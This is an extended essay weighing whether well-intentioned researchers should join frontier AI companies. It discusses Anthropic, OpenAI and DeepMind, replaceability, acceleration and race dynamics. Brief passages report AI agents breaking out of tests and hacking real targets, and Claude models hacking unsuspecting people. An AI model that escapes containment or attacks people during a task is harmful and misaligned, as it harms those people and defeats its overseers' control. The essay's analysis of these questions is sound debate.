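# Should well-intentioned researchers do dangerous AI work? The argument for taking part and its record in practice

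## What the argument says and the terms it uses

Researchers who fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe often get the chance to help build it, because the companies that train the most capable systems also hire people to study how those systems might go wrong. Some accept because they think somebody will build the technology anyway, and it should be somebody who takes the danger seriously. Others refuse, or later leave, because they think this reasoning draws talented people into a dangerous project and lets them feel good about it.

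The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after almost seven years, much of it spent on the risks of AI, to help the AI company Anthropic design the character of its model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) put the probability that AI destroys "the entire future of the human species" in double digits, and wrote that Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing such an outcome or playing an important part in it. He took the job because he thought it might be his best way to help, though he said he was not sure.

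Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He publicly accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. He urged other researchers to ask whether "it's happening anyway" was a good enough reason to keep their heads down. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, not fake. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he was worried about what racing would make the company do later.

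Carlsmith and Coxon largely agree about the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent, and stayed in his job. People can't decide whether to work on the technology based on fear of it alone. The decision also depends heavily on what would happen if they stayed away.

### Terms and companies

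*Capabilities* are what an AI system can do, whatever people use it for. *Safety research* aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to detect when they do not; its central part is called *alignment*. The two overlap because a model that does what its users want is also a better product. *Capability-relevant work* is therefore a useful wider term for any research that makes AI systems more capable or more useful, intentionally or not.

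*Core views on AI safety* (2023) sorts Anthropic's research into capabilities, "alignment capabilities" (new training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless) and "alignment science" (testing whether those methods work and whether the models really are aligned). Training a model towards outputs that people rate highly counts as alignment capabilities. Anthropic acknowledges that this technique also makes money and that people in the field dispute whether it "really" was safety research, but the company says it was. Research intended to improve safety can thus produce techniques that competitors also want.

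A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability of the day. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A company can exceed this threshold and still be far behind the leaders, and the law requires officials to review the definition every year. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses no fixed threshold, so the boundary moves as the technology improves.

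Three frontier developers come up constantly in this debate, and the founders of each included people who had publicly voiced concern about the dangers early on. DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, is now Google's AI laboratory under the name Google DeepMind. OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a nonprofit, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes Claude. All three have grown well beyond small research groups. Nolan reports that in September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to offer shares to the public, and that Anthropic's offering could value it at close to $2 trillion.

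*Replaceability* is the degree to which someone else would do the same work if a given person or company did not. An engineer whose post another engineer would fill within a month is highly replaceable, unlike a scientist with an idea that nobody else would have had for five years. *Uptake* is other people's use of an idea, possibly for purposes its authors don't share. A safety team may invent a training method to make models more honest, and a rival may adopt it to sell more subscriptions.

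### The premises

Spelled out, the argument for taking part has four premises:

1. If we do not do this work, others will.
2. Who does it affects the outcome.
3. We would do it more safely than they would.
4. Our doing it adds little danger of its own.

It follows from these premises that the world is safer if we take part. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar argument in a 2015 email, before the company existed. Anthropic gives its version in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document that guides Claude's training, of which Carlsmith became a lead author. *Claude's Constitution* calls the company's position "a calculated bet": "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. Inevitability is a condition here, so the case for the bet is only as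 strong as the case that powerful AI is coming regardless.

Each premise could be false. If nobody else would do the work, a researcher who refuses prevents it. If no developer could make a very advanced system safe, it makes no difference who builds it. Anthropic takes this second possibility seriously. Its *Core views* describes a "pessimistic" scenario in which AI safety is essentially unsolvable. In that case, the company wrote, "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems", and its own role would be to sound the alarm. It added that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot. By the company's own account, then, the argument for building depends on a technical question that nobody had settled when the building began.

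The claim that our own work adds little danger is the easiest to leave out, perhaps because it is the least comfortable. Anthropic addressed it in 2023. The company argued that serious safety research needs the largest models, since some problems may appear only in systems near human level. It called this "a difficult trade-off" because research done for safety might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. As one precaution, it generally did not publish its capabilities work. But large models are expensive, and Askell and colleagues describe commercial success as central to the mission because it pays for research on frontier models and gives the company influence over policy and industry norms. A company that must sell its models to stay at the frontier has to compete for customers, and its competitors will respond.

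The remaining claim, that "we" would do it more safely, depends on who "we" are. Coxon described a common view among Anthropic's staff that no rival would act as responsibly as they would. Samuel Marks, who leads another of Anthropic's safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that AI companies keep building partly out of fear of "less responsible" competitors. Every company can hold this view of itself, but they cannot all be right.

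"Well-intentioned", likewise, is usually the researchers' own description of themselves. There is decent evidence that their fear, at least, is real. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) responds to the suspicion that company leaders talk about extinction to raise their share prices. The best evidence there is that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was debating the risk of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when Amodei did not work in technology. That is hard to explain as marketing, but it does not show that the worry governs what the company does. In *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, the journalist Thompson (2026) was struck by how little the worry seems to affect what AI leaders do, since they sign letters asking the world to slow them down and then go back to work on more powerful models.

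Others doubt that the researchers' intentions are good. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) argues that some people at AI companies are utilitarians, who judge actions by the total welfare they produce. These people, Hendrycks argues, imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. If Hendrycks is right, they are dangerous because of intentions they consider good.

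When readers pressed him about money, Carlsmith decided to accept Anthropic shares for the time being and conceded that they create a real conflict of interest, since a decision in favour of safety could cost shareholders a great deal. He said the opinions of his future colleagues could also distort his judgement. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he told Axios that he still held equity in OpenAI. These pressures don't prove that anyone acted in bad faith, but they are a reason to judge the claim of greater safety by conduct.

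### The comparison as a formula

The premises say nothing about size, and size matters here. A developer may be somewhat safer than its rivals and still do more harm by joining in than by staying out. A simple sum makes this visible:

Cost of refusing = p × Ho

Cost of taking part = Hs + A − B

Here p is the chance that others do the work if we refuse, and Ho is the expected harm if they do. Hs is the expected harm if we do it ourselves. A is the additional harm from speeding others up, either because they use our ideas or because they compete with us. B, the safety benefit, is the harm that our taking part prevents elsewhere, for example because other companies adopt our safeguards. B excludes the benefit of taking greater care with our own systems, because Hs already counts it.

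Suppose Ho = 10, Hs = 6 and B = 1, in arbitrary units. The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured these quantities.

| Chance others do it (p) | Harm from speeding others up (A) | Cost of refusing | Cost of taking part | Less harmful choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 5 | Taking part |
| 0.4 | 0 | 4 | 5 | Refusing |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 10 | Refusing |

In all three rows we are much safer than the others, 6 against 10, but in two of them we should still stay out. Taking part is better only when p is greater than (Hs + A − B) / Ho. With no acceleration, that threshold is 0.5. When A is 5, it rises to 1, so even if others are certain to do the work, taking part is no better than staying out.

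The sum fits a single job better than it fits a company. When one engineer turns down a post, another usually takes it, so one person's work replaces the other's. Anthropic, by contrast, added its work to that of OpenAI and DeepMind without replacing either. If the rivals are just as likely to build whether or not the new company exists, their harm, p × Ho, is on both sides of the comparison and roughly cancels out. Taking part is then better only if B is larger than Hs and A together. So even a new company that is safer than its rivals has to do enough good, by making them safer or in some other way, to outweigh all the danger it adds.

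Carlsmith's case for Anthropic weighs the company's contribution to racing, faster timelines and risky development against the good that a frontier company is well placed to do, such as publishing alignment research on the most advanced models, demonstrating alarming behaviour, and pressing for sound industry practices and regulation. He judges that the good outweighs the harm, and says he feels worse about the current landscape when he imagines it without Anthropic. He acknowledges that this exercise has a weak point, since it requires imagining what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He is also wary of any story in which the company does these good things in ways that cripple its business.

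### What the disputes are about

Most disputes over taking part concern one of these letters. Disputes over p are partly about timing. Somebody may be nearly certain to build a given system eventually but quite unlikely to build it next year, and a delay is useful if safety research advances in the meantime. Saying "it will happen anyway" leaves out this difference. p can also change. Carlsmith supports what he calls capability restraint, meaning coordination and enforcement to ensure that no one develops superintelligence until people understand far better how to do it safely. Nolan reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Success in either effort would lower p and so weaken the justification for the signatories' own jobs. Coxon thinks that insiders may also overestimate p. He described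 what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help to justify pressing ahead.

A concerns the past as well as the future, since one can ask how quickly others took up particular ideas and whether they would soon have found them anyway. Hs depends on whether a careful company stays careful when it is behind or when its safeguards reduce its sales. Coxon fears that a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners", which would raise Hs towards Ho. B depends on whether safety methods and good examples spread as readily as capabilities do.

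The formula leaves out the ordinary benefits of AI, such as those in medicine, and people who expect a lot from these benefits will want to add a term for them. Carlsmith thinks they do not currently justify the existential risk of developing superintelligence, and that the only viable justifications appeal to the possibility that someone else will develop it instead. He adds that this excuse also has bad versions, such as that of someone who reasons that others will build the technology anyway and wants "to be part of the action".

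People also disagree about whether a calculation of this kind settles what a person may do, and no estimate can resolve that. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but says this is not decisive for him, because a person might do good inside a harmful institution, and because moral rules that do not reduce to consequences might still forbid the work. His intuition is that they permit it for some people. Philosophers have argued over the same point since 1973, when Bernard Williams wrote about George, a chemist who must decide whether to take a weapons job that a more eager rival will otherwise get. The Current Affairs headline *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* expresses the opposite view, and for someone who holds it, a higher value of p is a reason to stop the others as well.

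## The case for taking part

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the staff would be paid like start-up employees if it worked. Musk replied that this was probably "worth a conversation", and OpenAI opened that December. *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, published by Internal Tech Emails, reproduces the exchange, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman.

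Altman did not say in that email why Google would be worse. The later messages in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* suggest that the founders mostly feared one company holding all the power. In June 2015 Altman wrote that AI should empower individuals, "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind caused him "extreme mental stress" and had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The founders' remedy was to give AI away, but an anonymous correspondent warned Musk in January 2016 that this might increase the risk to the world. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, replied that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI.

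### Worse developers

Altman's reasoning concerns p, the chance that others do the work, and Ho, the expected harm if they do. Anthropic's leaders still put p very high. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. In June 2026 Anthropic said that the world should have the option of a temporary pause, but that a meaningful one would need several well-resourced companies to take part, as Futurism reported. Anthropic explained, in remarks quoted by CFR (the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank), that developers can hide a training run far more easily than a missile silo, and that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead".

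Even if all that is right, a careful company has to take something away from the careless ones, or it just adds another source of danger. It might hire researchers or win customers who would otherwise have gone to them. Or it might reach some decisive level of capability before they do, which is what Altman meant by "first". Being first helps only if the first developer can shape what happens next. If several companies reach that level within a few months, being first may help very little.

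Researchers also can't easily know in advance which developer is worse. In September 2017 Sutskever and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything people can). They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create one, but warned that the company structure under negotiation would let Musk become a dictator too. Less than two years after OpenAI opened, two of its founders saw that their main backer could pose a threat similar to the one they had joined with him to prevent. This doesn't refute the argument, but estimates of the gap between Hs and Ho based on the founders' intentions will probably be wrong fairly often.

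A high p also doesn't excuse a company from trying to lower it. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher and critic of Anthropic who posts as So8res, says he has no confident answer on whether building AI can be moral if you think you'd do it more safely than others. But he argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that a company that takes on this job also takes on "an even greater responsibility" to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary.

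### Access to frontier models

A company could accept that it will not displace anybody and still think it must build large models to do safety research. Anthropic gave four reasons for this in its 2023 *Core views*.

1. Many of the most serious problems might arise only in systems near human level, so researchers without such systems would have little to work on.
2. Some safety methods work only on large models. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and in debate, AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge. A weak model does neither well enough to show whether the method works.
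3. Researchers need to see how safety methods and properties change as models grow, because what they care about is the safety of future models.
4. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody will need compelling evidence of it, and Anthropic expected that only large models could provide it.

Anthropic added that researchers need the model itself to retrain it or trace the computations inside it, so renting somebody else's model through the usual online interface is not enough.

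According to the access argument, access should increase B in the formula, through discoveries that other developers can use, and reduce Hs, through better control of the company's own systems. The downside is A, which is why Anthropic called the trade-off difficult, but it argued that too much caution would confine the most safety-conscious researchers to systems far behind the frontier. Early on, it tried to gain access without adding to the acceleration. It trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and began to deploy it only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

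That episode shows that the four reasons support having a model near the frontier and studying it, but that a company needs a further argument, about money or influence, to justify selling the most capable model on the market. The reasons also hold only if nobody can get the same access in another way. In 2026 Amodei proposed that AI companies admit "embedded evaluators", outside experts with access like that of employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some. If these arrangements give outsiders enough freedom to do research as well as audits, safety research needs at least one cooperative frontier developer, but not necessarily an additional one.

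### The race to the top

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI safety, publicly asked what Anthropic even was. He listed nine things that seemed at odds with its stated fears, including deals for $500 billion of computing power. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the text of Amodei's long reply. Amodei wrote that much of what Calvin criticised followed from the company's long-standing strategy, a "race to the top" in which a developer shows that responsible practice is possible and so helps to "raise the bar for the entire industry". He said these efforts are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier", and listed costly things Anthropic had done for safety.

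His November essay explains how this should work. Anthropic publishes safety techniques that other companies adopt, and detailed risk analyses that improve public oversight. Its responsible practices also attract talented people, which gives competitors a reason to match those practices. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies "almost without fail" take more interest in the practice. He denies that the race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

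All of this is about B. The argument works only if rivals adopt safeguards that they would otherwise have adopted later or not at all, and if those safeguards do more good than the added competition does harm. Amodei has an obvious interest in believing both, so a concession from a critic is stronger evidence than his anecdote. One appears in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a pseudonymous essay on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate takes place. The essay calls the strategy "deeply flawed" but grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

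Amodei concedes the main difficulty. He writes that the strategy works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field", so leading increases both B and A. How serious this is depends on how much influence a company loses by running second or third. Calvin's list included a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place", made after companies and the White House had agreed an accord on superintelligence. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled that better. A month later, Amodei wrote in a footnote that the race to the top still works "to some extent" for a company that isn't leading. If that is right, Anthropic could ease off and keep much of the benefit. But if the earlier comment is right, every safety-minded company has a reason to compete for a lead that only one can hold.

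Events in 2026 offer some support for the theory. After AI agents broke out of tests and hacked real targets, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training. Fortune (2026) said they appeared to be competing to show which was more attuned to safety, but also noted that neither wanted to slow down so much that it lost customers to a more capable product.

### A lead to spend later

Some people who want a careful company in front would use its lead differently. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, describes two plans. Plan A, which he prefers, is a global pause, ideally lasting decades. If nobody achieves one, Plan C is that the companies that take alignment seriously should get as far ahead as they can, then agree among themselves to pause when their systems are on the brink of superintelligence. They then "burn the lead" by using those systems for alignment research, and release a superintelligence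 they hope is aligned just before a less careful company catches up.

Alexander says that this is a dangerous plan with many subtle points to get right. He presents it as a fallback and defends it against people who think companies must stop at once, whatever their rivals do. He calls their position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) rejects most of Alexander's case in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, but agrees that a global pause probably won't happen and that a large share of the good outcomes therefore comes from handling the race well. He calls this Alexander's strongest point.

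The plan is meant to reduce Hs, the harm from a careful company's own systems, by giving the company time that it would not have in a close race. For the plan to work, the companies must have a lead, recognise the brink before they cross it, and then stop when their product is most valuable. The research must also produce results within the time available.

Alexander's examples are leads of two months and six months. Amodei says American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, in a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. CA23 expects Anthropic to end up with a lead of less than a month. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Anthropic recently postponed the main training of its next model from November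 to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to address safety and security concerns. A delay that long would use up most of a two-month lead and would be longer than the lead CA23 expects.

A joint pause would help because the time available would then depend on the lead over the nearest company outside the agreement. If every American frontier company joined, they could use their lead over China, which Amodei puts at 6 to 12 months. Plan C therefore looks far better as an agreement than as a plan for one company alone. An agreement also makes Plan C more like Plan A than the labels suggest, since the companies would have to trust one another when the temptation to break the agreement was strongest.

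Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the whole approach in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He argues that Plan C and the view of those who openly want America to dominate AI amount to the same argument: "we are the good guys", so we should accelerate. Everyone who follows this rule speeds up, including people who are wrong about being the good guys. Alexander replied, in a passage quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the most careful companies, which he accepted they might fail to agree on. This answers the charge that he prefers to race, but it doesn't solve the problem that, until the pause comes, a company following Plan C behaves exactly like one that never means to pause.

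One company may also be able to test the other companies' willingness sooner. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a company stop its capabilities research now, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody follows. The company would give up some of its lead to find out whether p is as high as people assume.

### Commercial success and political influence

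Anthropic also counts on commercial success to give it influence over policy. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, an outsider's sketch of the company's thinking, describes the strategy as staying at the frontier to have "a seat at the table" when governments make the hard decisions. CA23 lists this influence as a point in Anthropic's favour and calls commercial success "extremely useful" for gaining it.

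This could be the largest part of B, because a law also binds companies that wouldn't follow a good example, and one company's restraint could hardly achieve as much. Good rules would reduce Ho, and rules that slowed everyone down would also reduce p. In November 2026 Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without people, and would regulate the pace of frontier development generally.

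The argument works only if the company uses its influence to support rules that would burden it, and if lawmakers would have listened less to the case for those rules had the company been smaller or not existed. The record on the first point is mixed. Lansing (2026) points out in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that Anthropic publicly opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and then endorsed SB 53, which Lansing considers far weaker. Amodei says that Anthropic argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed. In October 2026, Anthropic's draft of a federal bill leaked. Mowshowitz thought it was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

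So a company's say in the rules has value, but how much depends on what the company argues for. A company that could lose a lot under strict rules may sincerely argue for milder ones.

### Overhang

In the arguments so far, the benefits of taking part are meant to justify speeding up AI. According to the overhang argument, speeding it up isn't harmful. An overhang is capability that existing resources would allow but that nobody has yet developed. If careful people hold back while chips improve and money accumulates, somebody may later use all those resources at once. The world would then get years of progress in a few months, and safety researchers and governments would have less time to react. If this argument is right, A in the formula is smaller, or even negative.

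Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, made a version of this argument in 2023 that concerns people's expectations more than their hardware. He argued that if researchers avoid a technique that makes models useful, people will underestimate AI for longer, and change will be more abrupt when they find out what it can do.

Suppose, for illustration, that the computing power a fixed budget can buy doubles every two years. After a six-year pause, better hardware alone would let the same budget buy eight times as much. By comparison, Anthropic estimated in 2023 that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, OpenAI's language models of 2019 and 2020, came mostly from about 250 times more computing power. At the assumed rate, a pause would have to last about sixteen years to build up a jump of that size. The overhang could grow much faster if companies kept buying chips during the pause or kept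 improving their methods on paper. A pause that covered only the largest training runs would allow both.

Conjecture, a London company that works on alignment, answered the argument in a 2023 essay called *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. The company argued that people who think unaligned AI has a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe should demand much stronger evidence than a plausible story about overhangs before they speed up progress towards such AI. The harm is certain and immediate, because everyone has less time, while the benefit depends on a forecast of how other people would behave years later.

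Using up an overhang can also leave a bigger one, because impressive products attract investment that pays for more chips. The argument holds only if resources would pile up at much the same rate whether or not anyone showed what they could do. The history of AI investment since ChatGPT makes that hard to believe.

Some who oppose a pause predict nearly the reverse of an overhang. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* that AI depends on investors' momentum, which would be hard to restart, so a pause "probably equals an AI winter", a long slump in funding and progress that would leave only the steady improvement of chips. wolajacy thinks this would be a disaster, because never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Someone who mainly wants time for safety research could accept this forecast and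 welcome the slump. An opponent of pausing can't confidently predict both that progress would collapse and that it would rebound sharply.

### What a critic grants Anthropic

CA23's essay mostly attacks a strategy that it infers from Anthropic's conduct. In this strategy, the company would race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pause there to do alignment research, and then gamble on a "pivotal act", a single drastic step that would end the danger from everyone else's AI. But the essay begins with six points in the strategy's defence. Two of them, the influence on policy and the improvement in rivals' practices, belong to arguments above. The other four have less to do with example or access.

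The first argument for taking part is that lasting safety from extinction is very hard to achieve, and this is one of very few plans for it that anyone has laid out in full. Critics of Anthropic should explain what happens if everyone else keeps doing dangerous AI work. But a complete plan can be worse than an incomplete one, particularly if its last step is a gamble.

CA23 also grants that the strategy might be the best available if the risk of misalignment is negligible. Hs would then be small, and the main dangers would come from people who misuse AI or seize power with it, so it would matter a great deal who developed powerful AI first. The outsider's sketch of Anthropic's thinking attributes similar beliefs to the company: that aligning superintelligence is probably not that hard, and that misuse by totalitarian regimes or rogue actors is reasonably likely. The strategy makes most sense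 to someone who is quite optimistic about alignment but quite worried about what other people would do with AI. This defence is not much use to someone who joins Anthropic because they fear losing control of AI, since it assumes that the risk they fear is negligible.

A third argument is that people today are not that moral, which might justify Anthropic in gathering power. This has some force against anyone who assumes that governments or voters would use superintelligence well. But the same doubt applies to Anthropic's staff, and Sutskever and Brockman warned in their letter to Musk that OpenAI, a project meant to prevent an AI dictatorship, could be structured in a way that let him become a dictator.

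Finally, CA23 considers Anthropic's models "obviously less prosaically misaligned" than OpenAI's, meaning that they misbehave less in ordinary, visible ways. This is the most concrete of the four arguments, because it concerns the gap between Hs and Ho in systems that already exist. But behaving better than OpenAI's models is a fairly low bar. Calvin's list mentions incidents in which Claude hacked unsuspecting people, which Anthropic first blamed on a misconfigured test in a letter to Congress that it later walked back. Good behaviour in today's models is also weak evidence about how systems far more capable than their makers would behave, and most of the expected harm comes from those systems.

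### One company and one employee

Nearly all of these arguments are about companies. Someone with a job offer also has to consider how things would differ if they turned it down, and the answer for one person need not match the answer for the company.

Alexander attributes separate claims to SURA's supporters. One is that companies must stop even if their rivals will not. Another is that employees should quit, whatever their role and even if their company is better than its competitors. A third concerns countries. A person can accept one of these claims and reject another. For instance, someone might think that Anthropic should stay in the race but that its capabilities researchers should find other work.

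The role matters more for an individual employee than in the argument about companies. Someone who joins a capabilities team and is no better than the next candidate adds almost nothing to A. Someone much better speeds the company up, so the excuse that somebody else would do the work is weakest for the most talented people, whom the companies most want. A safety researcher with unusual skills adds to B instead, and some safety work can only be done inside a company. Employees can also act together, as they did in the open letter calling for ways to slow AI development, where their signatures carried weight because of their jobs.

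The formula also omits the good that refusing can do. It sets the loss from refusing at p × Ho, but any good that comes from the refusal itself should be subtracted. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is the obvious example. In *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I.*, Yglesias (2026) recalls that he thought little of the news at first, but that it became "a huge national story" after the security breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The timing helped, and most resignations will get much less attention. But Amodei's account of the race to the top suggests that they matter somewhat. If companies change their practices because recruits explain why they turned down an offer, they should also notice when people explain why they won't work for any of these companies.

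## The case against taking part

Critics make three separate claims that are easy to confuse: that safety-minded people sped AI up, that they sped it up by more than they helped safety, and that they were wrong to do it. The first requires only that A in the formula be above zero, and a single day's acceleration would be enough. The second is a claim of net harm, so a critic has to weigh A against B and against the harm that others would have done anyway. The third also requires a moral premise, since people can do harm blamelessly or do good by means that nobody should use.

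### How the work reaches other developers

Most of the case against taking part depends on less careful teams using a careful team's work. The obvious route is publication, because anyone with enough computing power can repeat what a team describes. Even if a paper leaves out the method, competitors learn that the approach works, so they no longer risk wasting a year on a dead end. In 2019 OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 for about nine months, but it had already described its methods, and Connor Leahy used the description to train his own version.

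Anthropic tries to narrow this route by generally not publishing its capabilities work. But a product can spread an idea even without a paper. Rivals see what customers pay for, and executives who had rejected a line of research as too speculative now have sales figures to justify it. ChatGPT gave Google's managers a reason to fund an idea its researchers already had. The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote a history of OpenAI, reports that Google's leaders rejected an internal proposal to pool computing power for one giant model, and came round only after ChatGPT was released.

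Staff also take ideas with them when they change jobs. Geoffrey Irving led research in OpenAI's safety group before joining DeepMind in October 2019. According to Hao, Irving brought a memo that argued for scaling up language models and circulated it among his new colleagues. Even if a company can protect its code, people who leave keep their judgement about which experiments are worth running.

A company that wants to study frontier models also has to pay for them, so it shows investors what its models can do and promises more. Hao describes OpenAI researchers flying to Seattle in April 2019 to show Bill Gates an enlarged GPT-2, which persuaded him to support a Microsoft investment. Remmelt Ellen, who campaigns to restrict AI companies, similarly points out in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (2024) that Anthropic told investors it would build a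 model ten times more capable. In November 2026 Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest initial share offering ever, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. Other AI companies would have received some of that money if Anthropic had not existed, so the whole sum can't count as acceleration. But Anthropic will spend much of it on chips, and chipmakers respond to that demand by expanding production for everybody.

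Distrust can also lead people to start new companies. Altman and Musk started OpenAI because they did not want Google to develop advanced AI first. Dario Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI partly because they did not trust Altman. One of them told Hao that they were "on a clock", because the cost of training frontier models kept rising and would soon be too high for a new competitor. Sutskever has since left to found Safe Superintelligence. Each group could sincerely believe that it would be more careful than the people it was leaving or opposing, but each added a developer to the race. Founders who reason this way should expect others to start rival companies for the same reason.

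Safety methods can spread by the same routes, and Amodei's race to the top depends on this, so critics need a reason to think that capabilities spread more easily. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) argues that investment, papers, prestige and benchmark scores all reward capabilities far more than alignment. Rivals copy a more capable model to make money, but they usually need outside pressure to copy a safeguard that reduces sales. This argument is persuasive for expensive safeguards but less persuasive for techniques like RLHF, which make a model both better behaved and easier to sell. Critics, however, object to those techniques because they spread so well.

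### Fixing the faults that would have delayed release

Safety research might bring the danger closer even if no rival ever copied it. The computer engineer Wei Dai distinguishes "legible" safety problems, which company leaders and policymakers can see and understand, from "illegible" ones, which are obscure or easy to overlook. Leaders are unlikely to release a system while it has a serious problem they can see, but they may well release one with a problem they can't. Researchers who solve the legible problems therefore bring the release date forward and leave less time to solve the illegible ones.

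Suppose that a company will not release a system until it has fixed the visible faults, which will take three years, and that fixing a hidden fault would take four. The company releases the system after three years, when the hidden fault is still one year from a solution. If extra safety researchers halve the time needed to fix the visible faults, the company releases the system after eighteen months, when the hidden fault is still two and a half years from a solution. The extra researchers did real safety work, but the world is in more danger from the hidden fault than it would have been without them.

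One reader objected that capabilities research is different because it builds a dangerous thing directly, whereas safety research does harm only if other people respond badly to it. Dai replied that a more capable system also does harm only if somebody responds badly, by deploying it before it is safe or failing to secure it. Some capabilities work is also theoretical and builds nothing. If other people's bad decisions excuse the safety researcher, they seem to excuse the capabilities researcher too.

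That reply is sound but limited. Dai's argument also depends on visible faults delaying releases in practice, and the evidence for that is mixed. The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 fit the argument, but in 2023 Microsoft rushed out a chatbot that became notorious as Sydney, and restricted it after the public reacted. If companies release faulty systems anyway, fixing the faults prevents harm and does little to speed up releases. The argument also assumes that researchers learn little about hidden problems by working on visible ones. It is strongest for faults that annoy customers, which a company would have to fix before it could sell much.

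### Whether small accelerations add up

The usual reply to these objections is that others would soon have done the same. Paul Christiano's version, which Conjecture quotes at length, is that safety researchers contribute only a small part of total capabilities progress, because they are few, they are not trying to speed it up, and each extra person in a crowded field adds less than the one before.

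Conjecture doubts that the field was so crowded. It argues that few researchers worked at the cutting edge and that, before ChatGPT, they faced little market pressure, so useful ideas could go unused for years. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. A small circle of people around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, knew the technique a few years before it became widely known. Once it did, the companies began training models to reason this way, and the models became significantly more capable. The example shows that even if somebody else would have found an idea, the industry might not have used it just as soon. One well-chosen example can't establish how common such delays are.

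Conjecture also answers that if every alignment researcher dismisses their own contribution as too small to matter, the contributions "would quickly add up". Suppose, for illustration, that capability doubles every year and that one paper raises it by 1 percent. Every later level of capability then arrives about five days sooner. Fifty such papers bring it forward by more than eight months, though each of the fifty teams could truthfully say that its own paper made less than a week's difference.

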